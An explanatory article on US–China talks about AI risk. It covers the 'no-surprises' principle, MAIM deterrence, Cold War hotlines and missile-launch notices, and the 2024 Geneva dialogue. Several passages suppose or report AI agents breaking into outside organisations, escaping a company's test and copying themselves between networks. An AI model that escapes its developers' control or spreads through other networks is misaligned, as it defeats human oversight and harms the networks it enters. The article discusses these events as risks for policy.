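# US–China dialogue on AI risk, and the idea that rivals in AI should not surprise each other

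## Why surprise is dangerous between AI rivals

The United States and China are the two leading countries in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the work to build their successors. Companies in both countries compete to build these models, and both governments treat the outcome as a matter of national security. Officials from both governments have also held talks about the dangers of AI since 2024. Many of the proposals for those talks are based on the modest idea that rivals in AI should not take each other by surprise.

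Two situations illustrate the danger. In the first, a government learns late, and from its spies, that a laboratory in the other country has made a large advance. It does not know how far the advance goes or what its rival plans to do with it. In the second, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) breaks into the government's computers, and investigators trace it to the other country. Someone there may have ordered the attack, or the agent may have escaped from a company's test before any official there heard of it. Agents did break into outside organisations in 2026, and *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) gave such incidents as a reason for the two governments to talk.

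To an outside observer, an AI accident and an attack can look alike. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian, who works on security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists what might go wrong without anyone intending it: a technical error, a hallucination (a false output that a model presents as fact), skewed data, or two systems interacting in a way nobody planned. She argues that where trust is low, officials will tend to see such failures as intentional. She adds that finding out who did something and why is slow, while AI systems act fast, so officials have less time to assess an event before they have to respond.

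In the first case, the danger is to strategic stability, a condition in which neither rival has a strong reason to strike first or to race in a crisis. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that feedback loops in AI development could shift the balance of power quickly. The usual example is an AI system that helps its makers build a better one. A state that expects to fall further behind every month has a reason to act while action can still work. The leading state can follow the same reasoning, so it has grounds to fear an attack even if nobody has planned one.

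Three American writers, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, took this logic to its conclusion in a doctrine they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* sets out the argument. A rival with vastly more powerful AI would be a national security emergency, so no superpower will accept a large disadvantage. A state that sees a rival trying to gain dominance will therefore sabotage the project, either by quietly spoiling a training run (the long computation that produces a model) or by damaging the data centre. The expectation of sabotage deters every state from trying.

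The argument only works if states can see what their rivals are doing, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that they can't see it well enough. A government with poor information about a rival's AI work can miss a real advance, or it can mistake ordinary activity for a threat and sabotage something harmless. The second mistake matters even if nobody is ready to bomb a data centre, because the same misreading could lead to a retaliatory cyberattack or a crash programme.

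The political scientist James Fearon doubts that an AI advance could be such an emergency. His essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most valuable tasks at least as well as people. He argues that AGI would not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in one blow, nor give it a perfect defence. Nobody could test such an attack in the real world beforehand, and the defender has decoys, randomised movements and other means of delivery. If he is right, a government that discovers a rival's breakthrough late has lost much less than MAIM implies. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about the technology. A leader who wrongly thinks that a rival is about to neutralise his deterrent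 has the same motive to strike as one who is correct. So even if Fearon is right, his argument makes surprise less dangerous only to the extent that governments come to accept it.

### The security dilemma

In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one side's efforts to protect itself alarm the other, which responds in kind, until both are less safe than when they began. This can happen even if neither wants a fight. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai applied the idea to AI in May 2026, in a comment included in the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai argued that the harder each country seeks security through a technological lead, the more insecurity both may create, unless they adopt common guardrails.

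American arguments about slowing down are one example. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow their own AI development only as far as their lead over China allows, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, notes that people take this to require stricter limits on chip sales to China, measures to stop Chinese firms from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and faster American progress, including AI that improves AI. In Washington this can look like buying time to be careful, but a planner in Beijing sees a rival that speeds up while trying to hold China back, and has little reason to believe that the caution is sincere.

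AI makes the dilemma worse than many weapons do. A state can sometimes calm a rival by buying arms that are plainly defensive, such as fortifications. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so few AI systems are plainly defensive. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both the people who repair the software and the people who attack it. The speed of AI development adds to the problem. The two governments held their first official talks on AI risk in May 2024 and did not agree to resume them until May 2026, while companies kept releasing new models.

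Private companies lead AI development, which creates a problem that the nuclear rivals of the Cold War mostly did not face. A government that builds missiles knows what it is building and can decide what to tell the enemy. But an AI company can start a training run to beat a competitor in the same city, and its own government may learn the results only when everyone else does. The run still looks like a move by the state to the rival country.

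American companies lead in AI in late 2026, but estimates of the gap differ. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the newest scores, from 27 November, on the index of the ranking firm Artificial Analysis, where the American model Claude Fable 5.2 has 65 points and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro has 47. It also reports estimates that put the lag at six to nine months. In April the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Inc. Russia. Other measures show a much smaller gap. Stanford University's annual AI Index found that it had largely closed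 by the spring, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence who put the gap at 3 per cent of benchmark scores in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The 3 per cent appears to rest on one test, LiveBench, where the best DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Most of the information behind these scores stays inside the companies, which lead frontier development in both countries, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American agencies and offices that are involved, but none that is clearly responsible for evaluating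 models. An executive order of June 2026 began a classified testing process, but companies join it voluntarily, and Chinese ministries have a parallel problem.

For judging the risk of surprise, the lag in months is the more useful measure, because it shows roughly how long one side might hold a capability before the other does. A gap of six to nine months is awkward because it is long enough for a new capability to matter, but short enough that the side behind can hope to catch up, or the side in front can fear that its rival already has. The gap is also easy to misjudge. Schmidt told Gardels in *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, during the Biden administration, that China was about two years behind. He had visited the country and reviewed the state of AI there at some length, and few outsiders will ever get a better look. Epoch's measurements for the period since 2023 never show a lag of more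 than 14 months, though Schmidt may have had something broader in mind than model scores.

Better numbers might not reduce the anxiety anyway. Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Repeated evaluations over the past year had shown Chinese models behind, yet the belief that China was catching up or secretly winning persisted. She found most of the reasons people give for this belief weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity does not make up for a lack of chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian concludes that the anxiety is more psychological than factual.

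If published scores have not reassured American officials, more published scores probably won't either. But part of the fear is about what the scores leave out, such as an unreleased model or a hidden project. Only what the rival itself says about these, or a way to check it, could ease that fear.

### Transparency, notification and verification

A confidence-building measure is a step that reduces fear and misreading between rivals without limiting what they may build. Cold War governments used several, and Xiao cites their hotlines as a model for AI. Writers on AI often confuse transparency, notification and verification, three terms from that tradition. A hypothetical case helps to distinguish them.

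Suppose an American company plans to train a model with ten times the compute of any earlier model. (Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, counted in operations or in chips.) The company publishes the size of its new data centre and a summary of its safety plans, and American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on both. This is transparency, which means letting a rival see facts about one's AI programme, whether or not the rival can check them. The Americans chose what to show and when, and they could stop at any time.

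Now suppose the two governments have agreed to warn each other thirty days before any training run above a certain size, and the State Department sends Beijing such a warning. This is notification, a message that one state has promised to send another when a defined event is planned or has happened. It may contain less than the briefing did, but the promise makes it valuable because Chinese officials who receive no warning can conclude that there should be no such run.

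So far the Chinese have only the Americans' word. Verification means one state checking that another's statement is true or its promise kept. Chinese inspectors could do this by counting the chips at the site or reading a trustworthy record of what the chips have computed. Aarne and Petrie discuss hardware for this purpose that is still only a proposal, a small processor on each AI chip that would produce checkable claims about what the chip has done and will do.

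Notifications are useful even without verification, although a government can send a false one on time. A specific statement gives the rival's intelligence services something to compare with their own findings, and a government caught lying loses the benefit of every later message. This helps most with false alarms, the second of the two mistakes that AI Frontiers describes, because a rival that sees a burst of activity at a data centre already has an innocent explanation to test. It helps much less when a state has decided to hide a project altogether.

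*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, orders its measures by difficulty. An early stage includes exchanges of information and secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, to keep either side from interpreting rapid AI progress as a sign of imminent aggression. Commitments, limits and the foundations of verification come only in the next stage.

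### The no-surprises principle and its two forms

The no-surprises principle is the idea that rivals should tell each other about AI developments and accidents that the other might see as a threat, either in advance or as soon as they happen. It has no known founding text in AI policy and is best understood as a label for a group of related proposals, some of which don't use the term.

Diplomats used the phrase "no surprises" first, for relations between friends. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to the United States, describes a principle by which American presidents let Israeli leaders read and comment on major Middle East policy statements before their release. Oren writes in *So Much for No Surprises* that Ariel Sharon received President Bush's "Road Map" of 2002 two weeks early, but that President Obama gave his 2009 Cairo speech without warning and President Trump later surprised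 Israel with renewed talks with Iran. The custom covered policy statements rather than weapons and lasted only as long as the sitting president chose to keep it, and rivals can count on even less goodwill.

Schmidt is the clearest user of the phrase in writing about AI. He told Gardels that the United States and China should agree to tell each other before training something completely new at the frontier. He called this "a no-surprise rule" and compared it with the launch of ballistic missiles, which the nuclear powers track and acknowledge so that nobody mistakes a launch for an attack. He also suggested a "no-surprise" treaty as a starting point at an event of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks. Jaworek reports that he argued a secret test could be detected, and the discovery itself could trigger a reaction. The secrecy would therefore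 be dangerous whatever the test was for.

Schmidt was less sure that anyone could negotiate such an agreement. At the Aspen Security Forum, he asked who in the American government would handle a treaty on "AI surprises", and whom one would call in China, according to AI Business' *Eric Schmidt calls for superpowers to adopt a Cold War approach*. The Independent quotes him describing the old rule about nuclear tests as an example of "a balance of trust, or lack of trust". The words "lack of trust" matter because a rule of this kind is for governments that do not trust each other.

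These remarks all concern planned developments. Other proposals are for prompt warnings after accidents. Xiao wants the two countries to explore ways to communicate about AI incidents, especially when nobody yet knows who is responsible. Cai lists incident reporting, crisis communication and early warning among the subjects for cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose that officials exchange regular updates and perhaps commit to contacting each other when something urgent happens, though they don't use the no-surprises label.

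Governments have found the idea of avoiding surprises easier to accept when it applies to accidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that the new dialogue with China should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither the channel nor the exchange of testing methods involves advance notice of a training run.

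This is probably because a warning that an agent has escaped gives away less than notice of a planned development. The warning reveals an embarrassment, but it immediately benefits the sender by making the other side less likely to retaliate. Advance notice reveals strategy and possibly trade secrets, and as long as American companies are ahead, it would tend to give Beijing more valuable information than Washington receives. It may also prompt a rival to act while it still can, instead of calming it. Researchers have tried to model the conditions that determine which response is more likely.

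Each form has a practical weakness too. The accident form relies on someone recognizing an accident quickly. That someone is usually a company, which must then tell its government before the government can tell anyone else. A state could also pass off a deliberate attack as a runaway program. The planned form needs a definition of "completely new", but developers may not know in advance what a model will be able to do. Schmidt made this point to Gardels in another context, saying that a newly trained model may have learned things that nobody thinks to ask it about. A notice can include the size and start date of a training run, but not a confident prediction of what it will produce.

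Reassuring a rival can also conflict with ordinary defence. Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AI project into making the attack likely to fail, threatening retaliation, and reassuring the potential attacker. The first includes hiding the facilities, which conflicts with the transparency included in the third. A government that tells its rival where and when it will train its most important model makes sabotage easier, so it will want to reassure with as little detail as it can.

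How much the principle could achieve depends on where the danger comes from, and two authors in that collection disagree about this. Sarah Kreps thinks it comes mainly from the long period before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do or intend. She even suggests that a faster race might be more stable than a slow one if it were also more transparent. On her view, giving notice would address the main danger directly. Miles Brundage thinks the problem is speed, because companies and countries under pressure cut corners on safety and security. He expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. Two rivals could announce every training run to each other and still rush them all. The collection's editors add that competitive pressure may also make rivals less willing to be open with each other.

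## Hotlines and advance notice before AI

The missile notices that Schmidt wants to copy and the hotlines that Xiao cites both go back to agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. Most of these agreements are only a page or two long. Their possible lessons for AI depend on what event triggers a message, who sends it, how fast, and whether the other side can check it.

### The US–Soviet agreements

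During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev wrote to each other through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines* that Kennedy's advisers at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted. Two months after the crisis, the United States proposed a direct link. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the hotline opened on 30 August.

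The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow used teletype machines, not telephones. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, with a backup radio link through Tangier. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian. Under the annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963, Federation of American Scientists copy), each government supplied the other with printers for its own language and the code tapes for reading its messages.

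The memorandum provides the line for use in a "time of emergency" but does not define the term. The Americans left it open on purpose, arguing in a working paper of December 1962 that it was neither necessary nor desirable to list in advance the situations in which leaders might use the link. They had in mind a military crisis that directly threatened one of the two countries and moved too fast for normal consultation. The senders are the heads of government. The only requirement about speed is that the receiving government deliver a message promptly to its leader. Neither government has to send a message or reply to one, and the receiver has no right to check a message's claims.

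The hotline worked as designed, at least technically, during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged 20 messages between 5 and 10 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Office's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* records that Johnson approved one message at 11:54, Washington sent it at 11:58, and Moscow received it at 11:59. The Americans also used the line to keep Moscow from misreading the US fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

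The leaders' messages were less reassuring. On 10 June Kosygin warned of a clash that could end in "a grave catastrophe", and he complained that Johnson's assurances about an Israeli halt in Syria did not match his own information. Johnson responded by ordering the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. In Miller's reading, the hotline made the crisis worse at one critical moment. By his own account, Henry Kissinger used it during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 to keep up the pressure on Moscow. *The Soviet Use of the Hotline in the Six Day War*, by Simon and Simon, describes a problem with the hotline's speed. When leaders' messages travel faster than their diplomats' reports, the leaders decide without knowing what the diplomats know. The paper concludes that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis.

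The hotline left each leader free to decide when to write, but in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of certain events. The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), as published by the U.S. Department of State, requires each government to notify the other "immediately" of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The government that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless or destroy it. Both must also notify each other when their missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when something seems to be interfering with those systems or their communications. Urgent messages go mainly over the hotline. Each government must also give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the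 other.

The agreement has a large loophole. A government has to report its accidents and any strange warning signals only if it judges that they could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement also includes no inspections. A nuclear explosion would be hard to hide, but the Americans could not see a fault inside a Soviet warning system and would have to trust what Moscow told them. Each side may ask the other about an unexplained incident, but the other is not obliged to answer.

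The 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement deals with smaller dangers. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships had bumped into each other and aircraft had made threatening passes, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The agreement consists mostly of rules for crews. For example, they must not simulate attacks on the other navy's ships or shine lights at their bridges, and ships that spy on others must keep a safe distance. Each side must also, as a rule, announce actions that could endanger ships or aircraft three to five days ahead, through the public notices that sailors and pilots already read. After an incident, the two sides exchange information through their naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies meet once a year to review what happened.

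Checking is hardly a problem at sea, because both navies are usually present when something goes wrong. John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, and he credited the practical, navy-to-navy character of the process. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Lehman spoke for one of the parties and the summary contains no counts. But the meetings have lasted, and the US Navy describes annual consultations with Russia under the same agreement, except in 2020, because of the pandemic.

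Schmidt's comparison is with missile launches, and the rules on announcing them had gaps before 1988. The 1971 agreement covered launches toward the other country. The 1972 notices covered launches into international waters, but they only identified an area for ships and aircraft to avoid, without naming the hazard. A Soviet test that stayed inside Soviet territory needed no notice under either. President Reagan proposed in 1982 that the two sides announce every launch, and negotiators wrote this into the draft of a larger treaty on strategic arms. That treaty was still unfinished in May 1988, when the Americans offered to sign a separate agreement on launch notices. The Soviets agreed within the month.

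The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The launching government gives the planned date, the launch area, and the area where the warheads will come down. For a submarine launch, it may name only a sea or a quarter of an ocean, which protects the submarine's position. It gives coordinates for the impact area but decides how large that area is. A notice stays valid for four days, and the government does not have to report a cancellation or a delay within that time.

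These notices are sent by the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments agreed in 1987 to set up in Washington and Moscow, rather than by heads of government. Miller describes the centers' staff as on duty around the clock, exchanging routine information at working level. Because the notices arrive as routine business, neither leader has to wonder why the other is calling.

The agreement contains no inspections and has little need for them, because the receiver can check each notice against its own sensors. Early-warning satellites detect a ballistic missile's plume, and radars then track the missile. If a missile goes up without a notice, or lands far from the announced area, the receiver knows within minutes that the sender broke the rule.

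These notices have outlasted more ambitious agreements. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Three months later, Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reported that the two countries still exchanged launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Russia and China have a similar arrangement, and so do India and Pakistan. The notices have probably continued because a government gives up very little by sending a date and two rough locations.

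### The US–China agreements

American officials considered a hotline with Beijing as early as March 1971, while they prepared the opening to China. In a memorandum that Miller quotes, they predicted that the Chinese "could easily accept this proposal". The two governments announced a secure telephone link between their presidents in April 1998, two years after a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait.

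The United States and China signed a maritime agreement in January 1998. It borrowed from the 1972 U.S.–Soviet agreement, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute, the negotiators avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it recalled the Cold War. They also left out the signals that American and Soviet captains had used to show each other their intentions. The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), in the Federation of American Scientists' copy, provides for annual meetings of two or three days, working groups, and special meetings when both sides want one. It does not give captains anyone to call after a collision, or require either government to notify the other of an incident or explain it by a deadline.

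The two governments agreed on a direct line between their defence ministries in February 2008, after years of negotiation. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces this history and much of what followed. Two nonbinding memoranda came in 2014. In the preamble to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), both sides commit to reducing the potential for misunderstanding and miscalculation. According to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, the memorandum encourages each side to tell the other about major developments in its security policy and to let it observe major exercises. This is a much looser trigger for notice than a missile launch, because each ministry can decide what counts as major, and the other has no obvious way to notice an omission. An article carried by the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command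 reported at the time that the two sides had left notice of missile launches for later.

The other memorandum is closer to the 1972 agreement. It sets rules of behaviour for ships that meet at sea, and a supplement of September 2015 added rules for aircraft (USC U.S.-China Institute, 2015). Crews can see for themselves whether the other side follows the rules, as American and Soviet crews could. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, Zhou (2015), an honorary fellow at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science, called these the first confidence-building measures that the two militaries had managed to conclude. Zhou evidently did not count the maritime agreement of 1998.

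That same month Presidents Obama and Xi reached an understanding that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks for commercial advantage, or knowingly support others who did. Because this was a promise not to act, keeping it did not involve sending the other government any notice. The victim had to find an intrusion, trace it to a state, and show that the motive was commercial, because the understanding did not cover ordinary spying. In 2014 Washington had indicted hackers with alleged ties to the Chinese military, and Beijing had responded by leaving a joint working group on cybersecurity. The two governments added a hotline for cybercrime in 2016.

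### Whether anyone answered

In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane near Hainan Island, killing the Chinese pilot. The 24 American crew members made an emergency landing on Hainan, where the Chinese authorities held them. The US ambassador in Beijing, Joseph Prueher, called the foreign ministry, but nobody there took his call for 12 hours. The presidential link and the maritime agreement were both three years old by then. The agreement allowed for special meetings, but only if both sides wanted one.

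Diplomats settled the matter after eleven days. The Atlantic Council credits careful public statements and private talks between officials, which gave President Jiang Zemin a way out. Its account gives no role to a hotline. The settlement might have taken longer, since Jiang had refused President Clinton's calls for several days in 1999 after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

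The Chinese balloon that crossed the continental United States in February 2023 was a better test, because by then the defence telephone link existed and American officials thought it was meant for this kind of event. The United States said the balloon was for spying, and China said it was a civilian research craft blown off course. Shortly after the US Air Force shot it down, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the link. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports that nobody picked up. China's defence ministry explained that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talking. Fortune (2023) reported that a few days later Ely Ratner, an assistant defence secretary, told the Senate that American generals were still trying to open more lines but that the Chinese military "is not answering that call".

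Austin and the chairman of the joint chiefs, Mark Milley, had failed to reach anyone in 2022 either, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. When a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone in 2016, the Chinese crew acknowledged the American radio messages and then ignored them. According to *A Crisis in Communication* (Chen, 2023), China consistently refuses American calls during crises.

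At least once, the Chinese side did take a call on the defence line when tensions were high. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese officials worried that President Trump might start a military confrontation before the American election. Unofficial contacts between the two countries passed word of this worry to the Pentagon. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then used the line to tell his Chinese counterpart that no attack was coming.

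The list may make the hotlines look worse than they are, because an unanswered call soon reaches the newspapers, while a successful one may stay secret for decades. None of these crises ended in fighting, and the International Crisis Group judged that the US–China mechanisms had contributed to overall stability, though the two sides had implemented them imperfectly. But nobody picked up quickly in either 2001 or 2023, despite 22 years of negotiation between the two crises.

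### Why China is reluctant

Freeman and McFarland take their title from one explanation, that Chinese leaders see crisis lines as seatbelts for speeders. American ships and aircraft operate close to the Chinese coast, and Beijing wants them to leave. Anything that makes these encounters safer also makes it easier for the Americans to keep coming, just as a seatbelt encourages a driver to go faster. On this view, a hotline or an agreed code of conduct implies some approval of the activity China objects to. Fortune described a related suspicion, that Washington uses phone calls to escape the consequences of a provocation.

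The other explanation is that openness hurts the weaker side. Hu Bo of Peking University points out that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly balanced in military power, while the United States and China are not. A strong state can reveal a good deal about its forces and still deter an attack, but a weaker one may depend on its enemy not knowing how many missiles it has or where they are. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that China therefore prioritizes secrecy and the ability to retaliate over reassurance. Moscow and Washington also each feared a surprise nuclear attack by the other, so both could gain from calming messages.

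The seatbelt explanation fits the telephone record better. In 1999, 2001, 2022 and 2023, the call came after an American action that Beijing resented, and answering would have helped the Americans move past it. In 2020, by contrast, China feared an attack, and its officials wanted to hear from Milley. Weakness doesn't explain the unanswered calls very well, because a minister can answer without revealing anything. It explains much better why China has been slow to share facts about its forces, though China did agree to exchange launch notices with Russia, which has a far larger nuclear arsenal. Perhaps weakness discourages openness only toward a country that one might have to fight.

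Freeman and McFarland add that Chinese strategists write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call would waste. They also say Beijing regards the American interest in hotlines as a distraction from what it sees as the root problem, that Washington does not accept China's political system or respect its core interests. This explanation is consistent with Chinese conduct, though a critic in Washington could call it an excuse. Beijing has repeatedly been willing to negotiate new lines after a crisis has passed and relations are improving.

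Another obstacle is that Chinese officials below the top have little authority to speak to a foreign government, and one who did so on his own could face charges of foreign influence. So nobody answers until the leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days. If this is right, even a Chinese government that wanted to use a hotline would be slow to respond. Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, has suggested a text-only line with a way to confirm that a message has arrived without replying to it. A junior officer could send that confirmation. The 1963 hotline also carried text, partly to give leaders time to read and think.

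### What carries over to AI

The 1971 agreement is the closest match for AI accidents. Its duties begin with an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained event, which fairly describes an AI agent's escape from a test. The clause about interference with warning systems could apply to such an agent almost word for word. American officials announced plans for a broadly similar incident line before the September 2026 summit, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) discuss in *Before the first AI crisis*. After 2001 and 2023, it is fair to worry that no one in Beijing will answer it. The 2020 call gives some reason for hope, since Beijing would want to know that an American agent was loose in Chinese networks. The prospects are worse if Washington is calling to complain about an agent it has traced to China.

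The pace of earlier crisis communication would be harder to carry over to AI. A 12-hour delay was tolerable in 2001, when the aircraft was already on the ground, but a program that copies itself between networks would keep spreading while leaders met. This is a reason to prefer something like the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, whose staff exchange messages every day, to a special line used only in a crisis.

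Schmidt's rule about new frontier models is based on the missile launch notices of 1988, but such notices fit AI much less well. A missile launch is a discrete event with a date and a place. It is over in under an hour, and nobody disputes that it happened. A training run, by contrast, can last for months. Developers stop it, change something and start again, and they may keep improving the model long after the main computation ends. The two governments would therefore first have to agree on what counts as the launch. Even then, a notice could not include an equivalent of the missile's impact area, because developers cannot reliably predict what a run will produce.

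Other countries can see a missile launch but not a training run. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but one used to train a new model looks much like one used to answer customers' questions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear inspections, which rely on physical measurements. Inspectors measured the neutrons coming from Soviet warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. There is no accepted instrument of that kind for AI.

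This matters most when no notice arrives. If Moscow sends no launch notice, an American officer can check satellite data to confirm that nothing has been launched. A Chinese official who receives no notice of an American training run has no comparable way to check. There may be no run, the run may be secret, or an American company may not have told its own government about it yet.

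## The Geneva talks of May 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on the dangers of AI on 14 May 2024. Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed to the talks at a summit in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, which also restored high-level contacts between their militaries.

The two governments described this agreement differently from the start, with Washington emphasizing risk and Beijing emphasizing cooperation. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) says the leaders affirmed "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems". Biden (2023), in *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California*, promised that experts would meet to discuss "risk and safety issues". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the AI talks among areas for dialogue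 and cooperation, next to a working group on illegal drugs. It also reports Xi's complaint that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were stifling China's technology and denying its people their right to development.

Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written before the Geneva meeting, pointed out this difference and named two subjects that could ruin the talks. It expected the talks to make no progress if the Chinese used them to argue about export controls, because the Biden administration was determined to limit China's access to advanced chips. It also warned that the Americans would push the dialogue into a "cul-de-sac" if they used it to condemn Chinese surveillance.

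Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). They also ruled out joint research and did not want a joint statement. Breaking Defense wrote that they "seemed at pains to lower expectations". The Chinese announcement described a broader agenda. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the subjects as technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which could easily include chips.

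### The delegations

The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side met for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the White House National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. The other American officials came from the White House, the State Department and the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls.

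Yang Tao, who heads the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the talks for China. His delegation included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration (China's internet regulator) and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

Chhabra and Center worked on technology and its risks, while Yang's department deals with the United States on every subject, including AI. Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race* argues that the Chinese leadership considers international talks on AI too important to leave to technical experts or company bosses. On this reading, Beijing saw the Geneva meeting as being about relations with Washington first and AI second. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article from May 2026,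 compares the meeting with earlier climate talks, which China had also used to steady the relationship.

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, draws a sharper contrast, saying that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The list of agencies suggests that this is a little too simple. The Cyberspace Administration had written China's only binding national rules on AI at the time, so someone on the Chinese side probably knew the subject. But Geopolitechs describes that agency and the other technical ones as playing a supporting role, so they would not have set the agenda.

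Neither government's list includes its defence ministry, so the delegations were poorly placed to discuss AI in weapons in any detail.

### Two accounts of one meeting

Both governments published short summaries the next day. The White House published *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The Chinese government's website carried the foreign ministry's account in English as CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), and Geopolitechs translated a longer version.

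| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "candid and constructive" | "in-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subjects | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | Risks of AI, global governance, other issues of concern, and AI's economic and social uses |
| What AI should be | Safe, secure and trustworthy | People-centred, beneficial, safe and fair |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" of China in AI |
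| International rules | Continue to build global consensus | The United Nations as main channel, with a widely accepted framework and standards |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in California |

The American statement omits China's protest about technology restrictions, and the Chinese statement omits the American accusation that China had misused AI. *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, an Associated Press report carried by PBS, combines the two accounts.

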